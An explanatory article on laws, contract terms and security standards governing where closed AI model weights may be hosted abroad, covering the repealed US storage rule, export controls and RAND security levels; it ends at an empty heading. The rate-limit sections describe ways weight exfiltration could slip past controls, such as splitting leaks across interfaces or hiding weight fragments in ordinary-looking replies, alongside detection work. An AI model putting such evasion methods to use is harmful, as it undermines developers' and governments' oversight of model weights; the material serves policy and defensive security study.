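# Controls on Where AI Model Weights May Be Hosted Abroad

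## What it means to host a model in another country

Controls on hosting AI models abroad are the laws, contract terms and technical checks that govern whether and on what conditions a working copy of a model's weights may be kept in a foreign data center. The weights are a file of numbers, and anyone who has that file, enough suitable chips and some fairly standard software can run the model without the developer's help. Governments and AI companies therefore pay attention to where the copies are, who looks after them and whose law applies there.

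### Weights, inference and interfaces

Today's AI models are neural networks, which are layers of small computing units with connections between them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines weights as the numbers that represent the strength of those connections. During training, an algorithm shows the model billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. For the largest models, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result is a fixed set of learned numbers. These also include "biases", constants that the network adds along the way, and engineers call the two together "parameters". Most writing on security uses "weights" for the whole set.

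Inference is the use of a trained model on new input. The operator first loads the weights from storage into the memory of the AI chips. When a request arrives, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (about four tokens for every three English words), and turns each token into a list of numbers. The chips multiply and add these numbers with the weights, layer after layer, until the last layer produces a score for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token. A 500-word answer takes well over 600 of these passes through the model, and many current models also write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. Every pass uses the weights, so they have to be in the memory of the machines that do the computation. Hosting a model therefore means keeping a usable copy of its weights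 in a data center, normally to answer users' requests from there.

Most people who use a model never have a copy of its weights. They reach it through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and they receive only the model's answers. The provider can log or filter the requests, close an account or withdraw the model.

Someone with a copy of the weights is under none of these constraints. They can run the model in private, train it further so that it stops refusing certain requests, and copy it again. A 2024 RAND report on protecting weights from theft lists only two other things a thief would need: computing power for inference, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the model's architecture (the layout of its layers), which the thief might work out from the weights. Training a comparable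 model costs far more, with reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These figures are for 2023 models, and both inference and training costs have changed since.

A model is closed-weight if its developer has not published the weights and offers access only through an interface. It is open-weight if anyone may download the weights. "Open source" is a narrower term that also requires releasing materials such as code and documentation on free terms. RAND observes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once its weights are public. Controls on hosting are therefore almost entirely about closed weights.

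The size of the file follows from a simple formula:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external disk. The number of bytes per parameter depends on the precision developers choose, and they often round the parameters after training so that the model takes up less memory, usually with a small loss in quality. RAND estimated that the weights of the leading models of 2024 took up terabytes and expected them to grow substantially.

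### Why developers place copies abroad

One reason to host a model in another country is to respond faster to users there. A signal in optical fiber covers roughly 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a user 10,000 kilometers from the data center waits about a tenth of a second longer for each exchange. Few people would notice this in a written chat, but it matters more in a spoken conversation or when a program calls the model hundreds of times in a row.

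Electricity is often the harder limit. A large AI data center needs a grid connection, cooling and good network links, and a developer that cannot get these soon enough at home looks abroad. The same needs limit which countries it can choose. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes limited grid capacity, scarce water and poor connectivity as barriers for whole regions, however good their software may be. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarizes a census of the chips that public cloud companies rent out, which found most of the advanced capacity in a small number of countries. Researchers now speak of a "Compute North", with enough capacity to develop models, a "Compute South", with machines suited mainly to running finished ones, and a "Compute Desert", with no significant capacity. A developer can host a model for local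 users in the South as well as the North.

Developers also host models abroad to meet data residency requirements, which are laws or contract terms that keep certain data in a particular country. A hospital under such a requirement may be unable to send patient records to a model in another country, in which case the developer has to host a copy in the hospital's country. Other customers want a local copy even without such a requirement, often because they dislike depending on a foreign one. Governments encourage local hosting. India's data center policy and the European Commission's plan for AI both present domestic data centers as a matter of national or European interest.

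### The parties and their countries

Five parties have a part in a hosted model, and each may come from a different country.

- The owner of the weights is normally the developer.
- The owner of the chips may be a cloud company, an investment fund or a state firm, and may lease them to others.
- The operator is the company whose staff run the machines.
- The host state is the country whose territory and law the data center is under.
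- The user sends the requests, possibly from a long way off.

Suppose an American developer rents chips owned by an Emirati fund, in a Norwegian data center run by a French company, and sells a Brazilian bank access to the model it hosts there. The model is physically in Norway, but all five countries' governments have some basis for claiming authority over what happens there.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes two principles of international law under which states can claim authority over a data center or its operator. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct on its own soil, so the host state has authority over the building and everything in it. Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own citizens and companies abroad, so the operator's home country also has a say. Both states can have a claim at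 once, but whether either can compel access to data or restrict the use of the machines depends on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states.

The same researchers tried to measure how often data centers have foreign operators. They collected public information on 775 data center projects outside the United States, built or planned, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, which made up 48 percent of the total investment. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the American shares were 27 percent by number and 56 percent by investment. Chinese companies operated 8 percent of the projects, with 5 percent of the investment, but these figures are probably too low because information on Chinese projects is scarce. All of these measurements are approximate, because the researchers used investment as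 a stand-in for computing power and could not identify an operator for 53 percent of the projects, which made up 36 percent of the investment.

American export controls can also apply to the chips that run a model abroad. Under its foreign direct product rules, the United States claims authority over certain goods made entirely abroad with American technology. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), advises data centers that such controls can apply throughout a chip's life, including storage and disposal. It also warns that customers in China may be unable to sign a contract clause accepting that American export law applies to them. A data center with American-designed chips and Chinese customers can therefore face conflicting demands from two legal systems.

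### Five dangers and four questions

Hosting a model abroad creates five risks. An outside attacker or an employee may steal the weights. The host state may use its laws to force the operator to hand over the weights or users' data. A government may seize the facility, or an enemy may destroy it. Users may misuse the model, such as for cyberattacks or weapons development. Finally, the developer or its government may cut off access for a country that relies on the model.

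A government or company that wants to limit these dangers can ask where a facility is, who owns and runs it, how it is secured, and who may use the model. Most controls combine several of these. One example, though it covers chips and not weights, is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect in November 2026. It comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls on most commercial goods and technology.

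Whether exporters need a license to send advanced AI chips abroad depends partly on the destination and partly on where the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Exporters now need a license to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted to buyers who are not supposed to have them. The requirement for those five countries does not apply if the company receiving the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States and BIS receives certain reports.

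Exporters also need a license for chips if they know that the data center, wherever it is, will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in an arms-embargoed country (US Country Group D:5, which includes China and Russia). The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), notes that China includes Hong Kong for this purpose. Under BIS definitions, "know" covers awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products in an online shop or posts on a social network.

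Governments more often make security a condition of permission. For example, Morgan Lewis recounts that when the US government announced it would authorize chip exports to certain Middle Eastern countries, it said the licenses would carry "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Security conditions for weights can cover encryption, guards, checks on staff, and limits on which people and programs can read the weights.

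### Export, reexport and license

The American terms come up often in this field, partly because many developers and chip designers are American. The Export Administration Regulations define these terms, mostly in BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out what the regulations cover.

An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", so sending a file over a network counts just as mailing a disk does. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is also an export, called a deemed export. A reexport is a shipment or transmission of an item the regulations cover from one foreign country to another. Items of American origin remain covered wherever they are, so an American company that moves a controlled file from its data center in Ireland to one in Singapore is reexporting it. An in-country transfer is a change, within one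 foreign country, in who uses the item or what they use it for.

A license is permission that BIS issues for an export, reexport or other regulated activity. A license exception is a standing permission in the regulations that an exporter may use without applying if the transaction meets the stated conditions. Whether an activity covered by the regulations needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the purpose. The regulations generally do not cover information and software that their owner has published.

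Sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad is also not an export if the file has end-to-end encryption of a sufficient standard, nobody else receives the means to decrypt it, and the owner does not intentionally store it in an arms-embargoed country. A backup copy of a model's weights could meet these conditions, but a hosted model ordinarily could not, because the machines must decrypt the weights to compute with them. Sending an encrypted file first and the key later does not avoid the rules, because knowingly handing over a key that will release controlled technology or software requires the same authorization as handing over the technology or software itself.

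BIS created a separate category for closed weights in this system, ECCN 4E091, when it issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. The rule's provisions on where such weights could be kept (the storage rule) formally remained in place until BIS repealed them in November 2026.

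## The American rule on storing weights abroad, and its repeal

The storage rule was a small part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a regulation mostly about chips and known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It fills 41 pages of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The regulation took effect on January 13, 2025. Exporters had until May 15 of that year to comply, and until January 15, 2026 to meet its security conditions for facilities.

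BIS had to weigh American developers' need to keep copies of their models abroad, so that they could serve foreign customers well, against the risk of theft or diversion that each copy added, even in an allied country with strong export controls. It decided to let the most advanced weights leave the United States only for facilities with strong security, and generally only for companies from countries it trusted. The rule added no restrictions on using the models through an app or an API, so users could still reach them from anywhere.

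### Which weights the rule covered

BIS added ECCN 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, which names the goods, software and technology under specific controls. The entry covered the parameters (weights and biases) of any closed-weight model trained with 10^26 or more computing operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach the threshold, and 10,000 such chips would need just under four months. The count included later training such as fine-tuning, but not data collection or preparation.

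BIS used training computation as a stand-in for a model's capability. Developers set a computing budget before training starts, so the number is known early, and experts broadly agree that more computation produces a better model if the architecture stays the same. BIS called this a "reasonable proxy" and promised to consider better measures as they appeared. Its weakness is that developers can also make a model more capable by using more efficient training methods, or by letting it reason longer before it answers, without increasing the training computation.

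BIS did not set the threshold lower because models below it were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so it thought controlling them would achieve nothing. It expected the next generation, at 10^26 operations, to make dangerous activities considerably easier.

### The two exclusions

ECCN 4E091 did not cover published weights. BIS judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks, since small companies and independent researchers could build on and test them. A company could also download an open-weight model, train it further and keep the result private, provided the extra training used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the computation needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher.

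That matching figure was also the basis of the other exclusion. Call it N: the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks. The rule did not cover a closed model trained with fewer than N operations. The weights of a closed model therefore needed a license only if

training operations ≥ 10^26 and training operations ≥ N.

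Suppose developers have three closed models, trained with 1.2, 2 and 5 × 10^26 operations, and N is 6 × 10^25, so all three are covered. Someone then publishes a much better model, and N rises to 3 × 10^26. Only the largest closed model is still covered, although nobody has amended the rule. The allowance for private fine-tuning also rises, from 2 × 10^25 operations to 7.5 × 10^25.

The rule would therefore have covered fewer models as open-weight models improved, and more only when developers trained larger closed ones. In January 2025 BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so at first only the fixed threshold mattered. The publisher's nationality made no difference, so a Chinese company's open release could have freed an American company's weights from control. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to divert a closed model when they could download a better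 one for free.

N would have been hard to determine. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls as training methods become more efficient, and the rule did not specify whose methods to assume. Exporters could classify their own models, relying on guidance from BIS or on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. They could also ask BIS for a ruling.

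### Headquarters and place

Section 742.6(a)(13) of the regulations required exporters to get a license before sending these weights to any country, even to their own data centers. But companies headquartered in the United States or another listed country did not need a license to let their own permanent foreign employees work with the weights.

Twelve of the 18 listed countries besides the United States were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose them because their governments had taken steps to prevent diversion and because it expected firms there to use advanced AI in ways that served shared interests.

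The regulation's restrictions depended mainly on where a company had its headquarters, according to the operative text reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. Under § 742.6(b)(14), BIS would have applied a presumption of denial if the company receiving the weights, or its ultimate parent, was headquartered outside the listed countries, and the applicant would have had to persuade BIS to approve the application.

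Companies headquartered in listed countries could use § 740.27(a)(3), the only license exception open to 4E091 weights, instead of applying for a license. The company obtaining the weights had to be outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and the weights had to be stored in a facility that met the rule's physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting requirements (paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of Supplement No. 10 to Part 748).

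| Company receiving the weights | Where it would store them | Treatment under the storage rule |
|---|---|---|
| American | France | No license needed if the facility met the security conditions |
| French | United Arab Emirates | No license needed if the facility met the security conditions |
| Emirati | United Arab Emirates | License needed, with a presumption of denial |
| Emirati | France | License needed, with a presumption of denial |
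| Chinese | China | License needed, with a presumption of denial |
| American or French | China | License needed, because the exception did not extend to China |

A French company could store the weights in the Emirates, which was not on the list, while an Emirati company would probably have been refused permission to store them even in a data center near Paris. Location was decisive only for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries.

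BIS's explanation of the rule is less consistent than the table. In one passage, BIS says it will apply a presumption of denial to every application involving weights. In another, it ties denial to the destination and says it will apply a presumption of approval for listed countries, which would have helped the Emirati company in France. The operative text, which alone has legal force, mentions only headquarters. It sets no presumption for an American company that wanted to store weights in China, although BIS's explanation points to denial there too.

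The rule was also unclear about whose headquarters mattered when several companies shared a facility. Under the text of the license exception, the recipient was the entity that owned the weights. In the arrangement described earlier, an American developer uses chips owned by an Emirati fund in a Norwegian data center run by a French company. On a literal reading, the developer could have used the exception for its weights. The fund would have needed a license for its chips.

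Paragraph 8 of Supplement No. 10 applied to "validated end users", companies that BIS approved in advance so that their data centers could receive large numbers of chips without a license for each shipment. These companies could store 4E091 weights in listed countries. Elsewhere, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, they could store them only in facilities that met the security conditions and were owned or operated by a company headquartered in a listed country.

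An Emirati company could therefore pass BIS's vetting and still be unable to keep the most advanced weights in its own building at home. Its chip allowance in each approved country would have risen from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to more than 5 billion in 2027. BIS evidently considered weights harder to control than chips, because officials can count and inspect chips but can do little about a second copy of a file.

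The chip provisions also limited hosting abroad. An American company with worldwide validated status could place at most half of its AI computing power outside the United States, at most a quarter outside the listed countries, and at most 7 percent in any one unlisted country.

### Weights trained outside the United States

The storage rule also applied to some foreign models. BIS added a foreign direct product rule, § 734.9(l), which extended the regulations to 4E091 weights produced abroad if the training used advanced chips or computers subject to US export controls. BIS believed that nobody could train at that scale without advanced chips, and it had found that many foreign developers used chips made directly with American technology.

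If a French company had trained a large closed model in Paris on American-designed chips, the weights would have been subject to American export law even if no American had taken part in the training. The company could have moved them to Sweden under the license exception, if the facility met the security conditions. It would have needed a license from Washington to sell a copy to an Emirati bank, and would probably not have received one. The weights would have remained under American export law even if the company had fine-tuned the model, rounded its parameters, or trained it further on chips outside American jurisdiction. The rule would not have applied to a developer that used only such chips from the start.

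The United States also relied on American cloud companies to watch for such models. A new warning sign, "red flag 28", applied when a cloud provider helped a company headquartered outside the listed countries train a model at this scale. The provider was to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights and, if so, either apply for a license or tell the customer that it had to get one.

### The arguments for and against

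The government's main argument for the rule was that a leak of weights cannot be undone. A stolen chip cannot be copied and eventually wears out, but BIS wrote that stolen weights can be copied and sent anywhere instantly, and that a terrorist group that obtained them might keep the model's abilities permanently. BIS considered the control on weights necessary alongside its chip controls, because a hostile state without enough chips to train a model might otherwise acquire a finished one. It also hoped that a staged release would give governments time to understand each generation of models before the weights spread.

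This is a strong case for guarding the weights well, but a weaker one for sorting companies by headquarters. A careless American operator can lose the weights as easily as a careless Emirati one, which is presumably why the security conditions applied to companies from listed countries too. The headquarters test makes more sense as protection against a deliberate handover, in which a company passes on the weights because its owners or its home government want it to. But a host state can also put pressure on a foreign company, and for a French operator in the Emirates the rule's only safeguard against this was the security conditions.

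Officials in the next administration objected to the AI Diffusion Rule as a whole. BIS called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said it would "stymie American innovation", according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Officials also complained that the rule damaged diplomatic relations by reducing dozens of countries to "second-tier status", according to Kharon, a company that sells research on sanctions and trade risks.

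The complaint about bureaucracy seems fairer for the chip provisions than for the storage rule. Few companies train models with 10^26 operations, and those headquartered in listed countries could mostly have used the exception without applying, though they would still have had to calculate N and bring their facilities up to standard.

The complaint about second-tier status is harder to dismiss. Under the rule, Emirati customers would have kept full use of the models over the network, and even through copies in their own country, as long as an American or French company held them. This would have dealt with slow connections and much of the demand for data residency. But the rule would have denied a copy to a government that wanted its own because it feared being cut off.

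A company not on the list that was refused a closed model would probably have turned to the best open-weight one, whoever published it. Gayed (2026), in the investor newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, makes a related argument about chips. He calls the controls on weights "central-planning overreach" and contends that the rule drove allied governments to negotiate with non-American hardware suppliers. If that happened, the rule's chip tiers are the likelier cause, because a control on 4E091 weights gives only developers who want to train beyond the reach of US controls a reason to buy different hardware.

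The exclusion for published weights also left a gap. A developer could not easily give its weights to a single Emirati company that BIS had vetted, but it could lawfully publish them for everyone, including hostile governments. Supplement No. 10 explicitly exempted intentional publication. The rule's defenders could reply that developers of the most advanced closed models have commercial reasons not to publish their weights, and that BIS had promised to keep monitoring the risks of open-weight models. Still, this part of the rule depended on developers' business decisions.

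### Announced in 2025, repealed in 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) received 67 public comments on the rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, BIS announced that it was starting to rescind it. According to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule's requirements and said that a replacement would follow. Morrison Foerster later wrote that the announcement came amid protests from industry and American partners and allies.

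The AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, however, because an announcement does not remove a regulation. On November 19, 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked for a ruling on whether the announcement was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress and to the head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, before the rules take effect, and gives Congress a quick procedure for overturning them.

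The Commerce Department explained that it had only begun rescinding the rule, and GAO agreed that the planned rescission was not a final action it could review. However, the law firm Pillsbury reports that GAO found the announcement's instruction not to enforce the rule to be a rule itself under the Act, and that BIS had not submitted it to Congress. The decision cast doubt on how the government had shelved the storage rule, but it did not require BIS to start enforcing it.

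BIS drafted a replacement. *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), a post on the regulatory blog Chemical Facility Security News, reported that a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" reached the White House's regulatory review office on February 26, 2026. The government's agenda of planned rules described the rule's purpose as rescinding parts of the AI Diffusion Rule and creating a more streamlined framework for the secure use of American AI abroad. That description does not mention storing weights, so it is unclear whether the draft covered it. BIS had withdrawn the draft by March 13, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) on the same blog.

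The rule was still formally in force, but officials had orders to ignore it. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) described the situation as unchanged at mid-year. In May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that its older controls still applied, including the license requirement for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries.

The formal repeal took effect on November 19, 2026, as part of the same rule (RIN 0694-AK50) that tightened controls on remote computing. The rule's official summary mostly concerns chips and data centers. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated that the government had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule and that the repeal formalized the announcement of May 2025. The summary gives no separate reason for dropping the control on weights, and the press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence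 Technology* (2026), does not mention weights. Under Executive Order 14434, BIS now writes "super intelligence" or "SI" for AI.

According to Gayed, BIS deleted ECCN 4E091, the foreign direct product rule for weights, the worldwide license requirement, red flag 28 and the regulations' definition of "model weights". BIS also removed the license exception, the list of trusted countries and the validated end-user scheme for data centers, which included paragraph 8. Morrison Foerster notes that two chip provisions of the 2025 rule remain: a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The public can comment on the changes until January 19, 2027.

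### What still applies to weights

Sending unpublished weights abroad is still an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that BIS has long treated offering software for download abroad as an export too. Historically, BIS did not count it as an export when a company let foreigners remotely use software on an American server, provided that they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology. A closed model hosted in Virginia and used from abroad fits that description, but placing a copy in Dubai is an export.

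Closed weights no longer have a category of their own, so they would ordinarily fall into EAR99, the residual class for items that the regulations cover but the Commerce Control List does not name. A model built for a controlled purpose, such as designing certain weapons, could instead fall under an entry on the list. Exporters can send EAR99 items to most of the world without a license, but they need one for embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea, and usually for companies on the Entity List, a register of foreign organizations that BIS considers a risk. Part 744 of the regulations also requires a license when the exporter knows that the item is for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, for missiles, or for certain foreign military-intelligence users.

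The Emirati company that faced a presumption of denial in January 2025 could now ordinarily receive an American developer's best closed weights without a license, however weak its security. The published regulations would allow the same for a commercial company in China that is not on the Entity List, unless its intended use brought it under Part 744. The Chinese company would still need a license for the advanced American chips to run the model on. BIS can close such a gap without a new regulation, because Part 744 lets it inform an individual company that a particular export needs a license.

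## Security conditions for a facility abroad

A government can also control hosting by setting a security standard and accepting any facility that meets it, regardless of country or owner. The storage rule did this in part, through paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of Supplement No. 10. BIS had written that supplement for its validated end users, but the license exception in its *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) extended the three paragraphs to any facility storing the most advanced closed weights under the exception, whether or not BIS had vetted the company.

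No facility had to prove that it met the conditions, because BIS shelved the rule before compliance was required. The text is still a useful example of a security standard for weights because its conditions are specific enough to check at an actual facility.

### What the three paragraphs required

Paragraph 14 relied mostly on existing American standards. BIS required facilities to meet FedRAMP High, the security requirements that the US program FedRAMP sets for cloud services handling federal agencies' most sensitive unclassified data. FedRAMP selects these requirements from SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). BIS also required nine further measures from the catalogue, including guards around the clock and tests in which hired intruders try to get into the building.

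An outside auditor had to certify compliance every year and make the result available to BIS. The auditor needed accreditation from FedRAMP, an American program, and experience certifying a cloud provider at the High level, even if the data center was in Sweden.

Server areas could not have windows. The operator had to keep a guard patrol on site at all hours or install an intrusion detection system with a response time of 15 minutes. The operator also needed hardware and software that could detect and defeat tampering, and a written analysis of the threats to the site, its weaknesses, the likelihood of an attack and the consequences.

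BIS also asked for procedures "to address and prevent seizure of chips". It did not explain what procedure would keep out a host state's police, and the clause did not mention weights. An operator with some warning could erase the weights much faster than it could remove the chips, but doing so would probably break local law if the police already had a court order.

Paragraph 18 required the operator to have a plan for vetting everyone with access to the data center or its systems. Before letting anyone in unescorted, the operator had to check US sanctions lists and exclude people who had worked for a government, army or intelligence service of Macau or an arms-embargoed country. People who had worked for private companies from those places could still qualify after extra vetting. The operator also had to run an insider-threat program to detect employees or contractors who might misuse their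 access.

These exclusions targeted China, Russia and other rivals of the United States. Paragraph 18 did not similarly exclude people who had served the host state, so a former Emirati intelligence officer could have worked unescorted in a data center in Abu Dhabi after passing the ordinary checks.

### The output-rate rule

Paragraph 15 covered AI systems. Operators had to follow the US National Security Agency's guidance on deploying them securely, keep records of use, and store the weights on dedicated devices that held no other organization's data. The storage requirement ruled out ordinary cloud services, in which many customers share machines.

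One condition relies on the size of the weights. A model's answers are short text and its weights are a very large file, so a connection fast enough to send the answers may be too slow to steal the weights. For every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, the operator had to determine how much data the interface needed to send out, monitor the flow, and prevent it from exceeding that rate. If the weights could leave through the interface within six months at the permitted rate, the operator could offer access only through "a narrow, well-defined API", such as one for inference or fine-tuning, and had to secure that API against attempts to extract the model.

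The dividing line follows from the size of the file:

rate in bits per second = file size in bits ÷ seconds in six months

For a one-terabyte model (8 × 10^12 bits) and a period of six months (about 1.58 × 10^7 seconds), the threshold is about 0.5 megabits, or 63 kilobytes, a second. At about four bytes of text per token, this is about 16,000 tokens a second. A service that writes 50 tokens a second for each user would reach the threshold with a little over 300 simultaneous users, so almost any large commercial service would exceed it.

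RAND had suggested much lower limits in 2024. It proposed a cap of about 1 percent of the weights a year for engineers who run their own code on machines that hold the weights. To defend against stronger attackers, it proposed capping everything a protected site sends out, including answers to users, at about 5 percent of the weights a year.

| Outbound rate | Time to copy a one-terabyte file | Text the connection could carry |
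|---|---|---|
| 2.5 kilobits a second (RAND's 1 percent a year) | 100 years | 80 tokens a second |
| 13 kilobits a second (RAND's 5 percent a year) | 20 years | 400 tokens a second |
| 0.5 megabits a second (the BIS line) | 6 months | 16,000 tokens a second |
| 100 megabits a second (a fast home connection) | 22 hours | 3 million tokens a second |
| 10 gigabits a second (a data center link) | 13 minutes | 300 million tokens a second |

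The BIS condition would have changed little for a chat service, which already gives its users a narrow API. It would have mattered more for other ways into the system, such as remote administration, backups and research tools. An engineer with an open 10-gigabit link could copy the model in minutes. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying how models work, give users full access to the weights.

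BIS left some room for evasion, or at least for generous interpretation. It did not say which file size to use, and rounding the weights to four bits each would halve both the one-terabyte file and the permitted rate. Some models consist of partly separate "experts", so a thief might also find a quarter of their weights useful. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the file, which would lower the BIS limit to about 1,600 tokens a second. BIS also applied the six-month test to each interface separately, so three interfaces just under the limit could together have leaked a full copy in about two months.

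### What rate limits can and cannot stop

A rate limit is good at stopping bulk copying over a network, even if nobody notices the attack. It works only if the attacker cannot switch it off, so RAND recommends enforcing it with hardware, such as limited-bandwidth cables, at the higher levels of security. It also gives defenders time to detect a slow leak before it is complete.

The experts RAND interviewed had a "heated debate" about the method. Some considered it extremely useful and easy to combine with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Differences in how much data sites need to send out partly explain the dispute. Under the 5 percent cap, a site with a one-terabyte model could serve about eight people at once at 50 tokens a second. The cap would barely affect a research site that only needs to send out the results of experiments.

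Rate limits do not stop a person from carrying out a disk, or an operator from handing over the weights under a court order. They offer little protection against distillation, because a rival can train on the model's answers without having the weights. An attacker who controls the inference server can also hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes checking replies for signs of this. Rate limits also do not protect the know-how behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (RAND, 2026) points out that someone can pass on some of these techniques in a short conversation.

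### RAND's five security levels

It is hard to judge whether security conditions are strict enough without specifying which attackers they should keep out. RAND's 2024 report, based on interviews with about 30 experts, therefore defined five security levels according to which attackers a system could probably stop.

- SL1 covers amateurs.
- SL2 covers professionals who make a moderate effort or attack whatever target is easiest.
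- SL3 covers organized cybercriminals and insiders, such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4 covers most ordinary operations by the leading state hacking groups.
- SL5 covers the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

RAND's measures for each security level include those for the levels below it. At SL2 a company mostly has to apply good industry practice without gaps. At SL3 it must keep the weights in a small number of central locations, let only about 20 people copy them, and have several people, including a senior executive, approve each new full copy, such as one for a new data center. At SL4 it needs hardware limits on output and four independent layers of defense, each of which should hold if the other three fail. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible".

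BIS's conditions mix features of SL3 and SL4. The dedicated devices, narrow interfaces and insider program resemble SL3. FedRAMP High comes from SL4, but it is only one item in RAND's long list for that level, and BIS did not require the hardware limits or the four layers. A facility that met paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 would probably have been a difficult target for criminals but a feasible one for a determined intelligence service.

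RAND's higher security levels are also hard to combine with the usual ways of hosting abroad. RAND suspected that ordinary cloud services could not meet SL4's storage conditions, and it required at least a separate room for the developer's hardware. SL4 also bars third parties from accessing the weights or the protected site. A developer that rents machines maintained by a foreign operator's staff would have to change that arrangement or accept a lower level.

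### What the labs and a newer standard commit to

The leading labs do not publish their current RAND security levels, according to the talk *Security* by Lisa Thiergart, who leads the work on a newer standard for SL5. She also said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected them to move the weights into data centers. Storing weights on those devices would fall short of SL3, whose first condition is central storage.

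Some labs publish policies that tie security measures to what a model can do. Anthropic issued its first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. Anthropic uses its own scale, so its "ASL-3" is not the same as RAND's SL3. In October 2024 it described the measures it was planning for ASL-3, including temporary access to weights with a colleague's approval, tools that let researchers work without direct access, fake weights as bait for intruders, and searches of its premises for listening devices.

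These policies can change quickly. Anthropic (2026) records that in May 2025 it amended a footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to cover sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. This is a serious gap for weights hosted abroad, because an employee under pressure from the host state is one of the likelier thieves. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the rewrite, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that security must now protect against insiders and that Anthropic recommends SL4 to the industry.

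Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary, and its July 2026 version, 3.4, opens with recommendations for industry-wide safety. These recommendations are weaker than a promise. Under the old policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic now thinks some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind.

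*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft published in March on behalf of a nonprofit task force, is more demanding. Contributors included OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, though contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. The standard is meant to defend against attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years and a budget of up to $1 billion.

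The draft builds on the same NIST catalogue as paragraph 14, and eventually on FedRAMP High, but sets much stricter requirements. Weights would stay in "weight enclaves", each within a single building and connected to nothing outside the company's isolated network. Hardware would cap the data leaving an enclave, and anything larger, such as a copy of the weights, would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Two people would have to be present in the protected rooms at all times.

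An SL5 site of this kind could not host a model for the public, because the draft allows no external network connections. The draft's main use case is a lab whose AI systems do research for the lab itself. The standard could therefore protect a research or training site in Norway, but a bank in Oslo could not send requests to that site.

### The same level at home and abroad?

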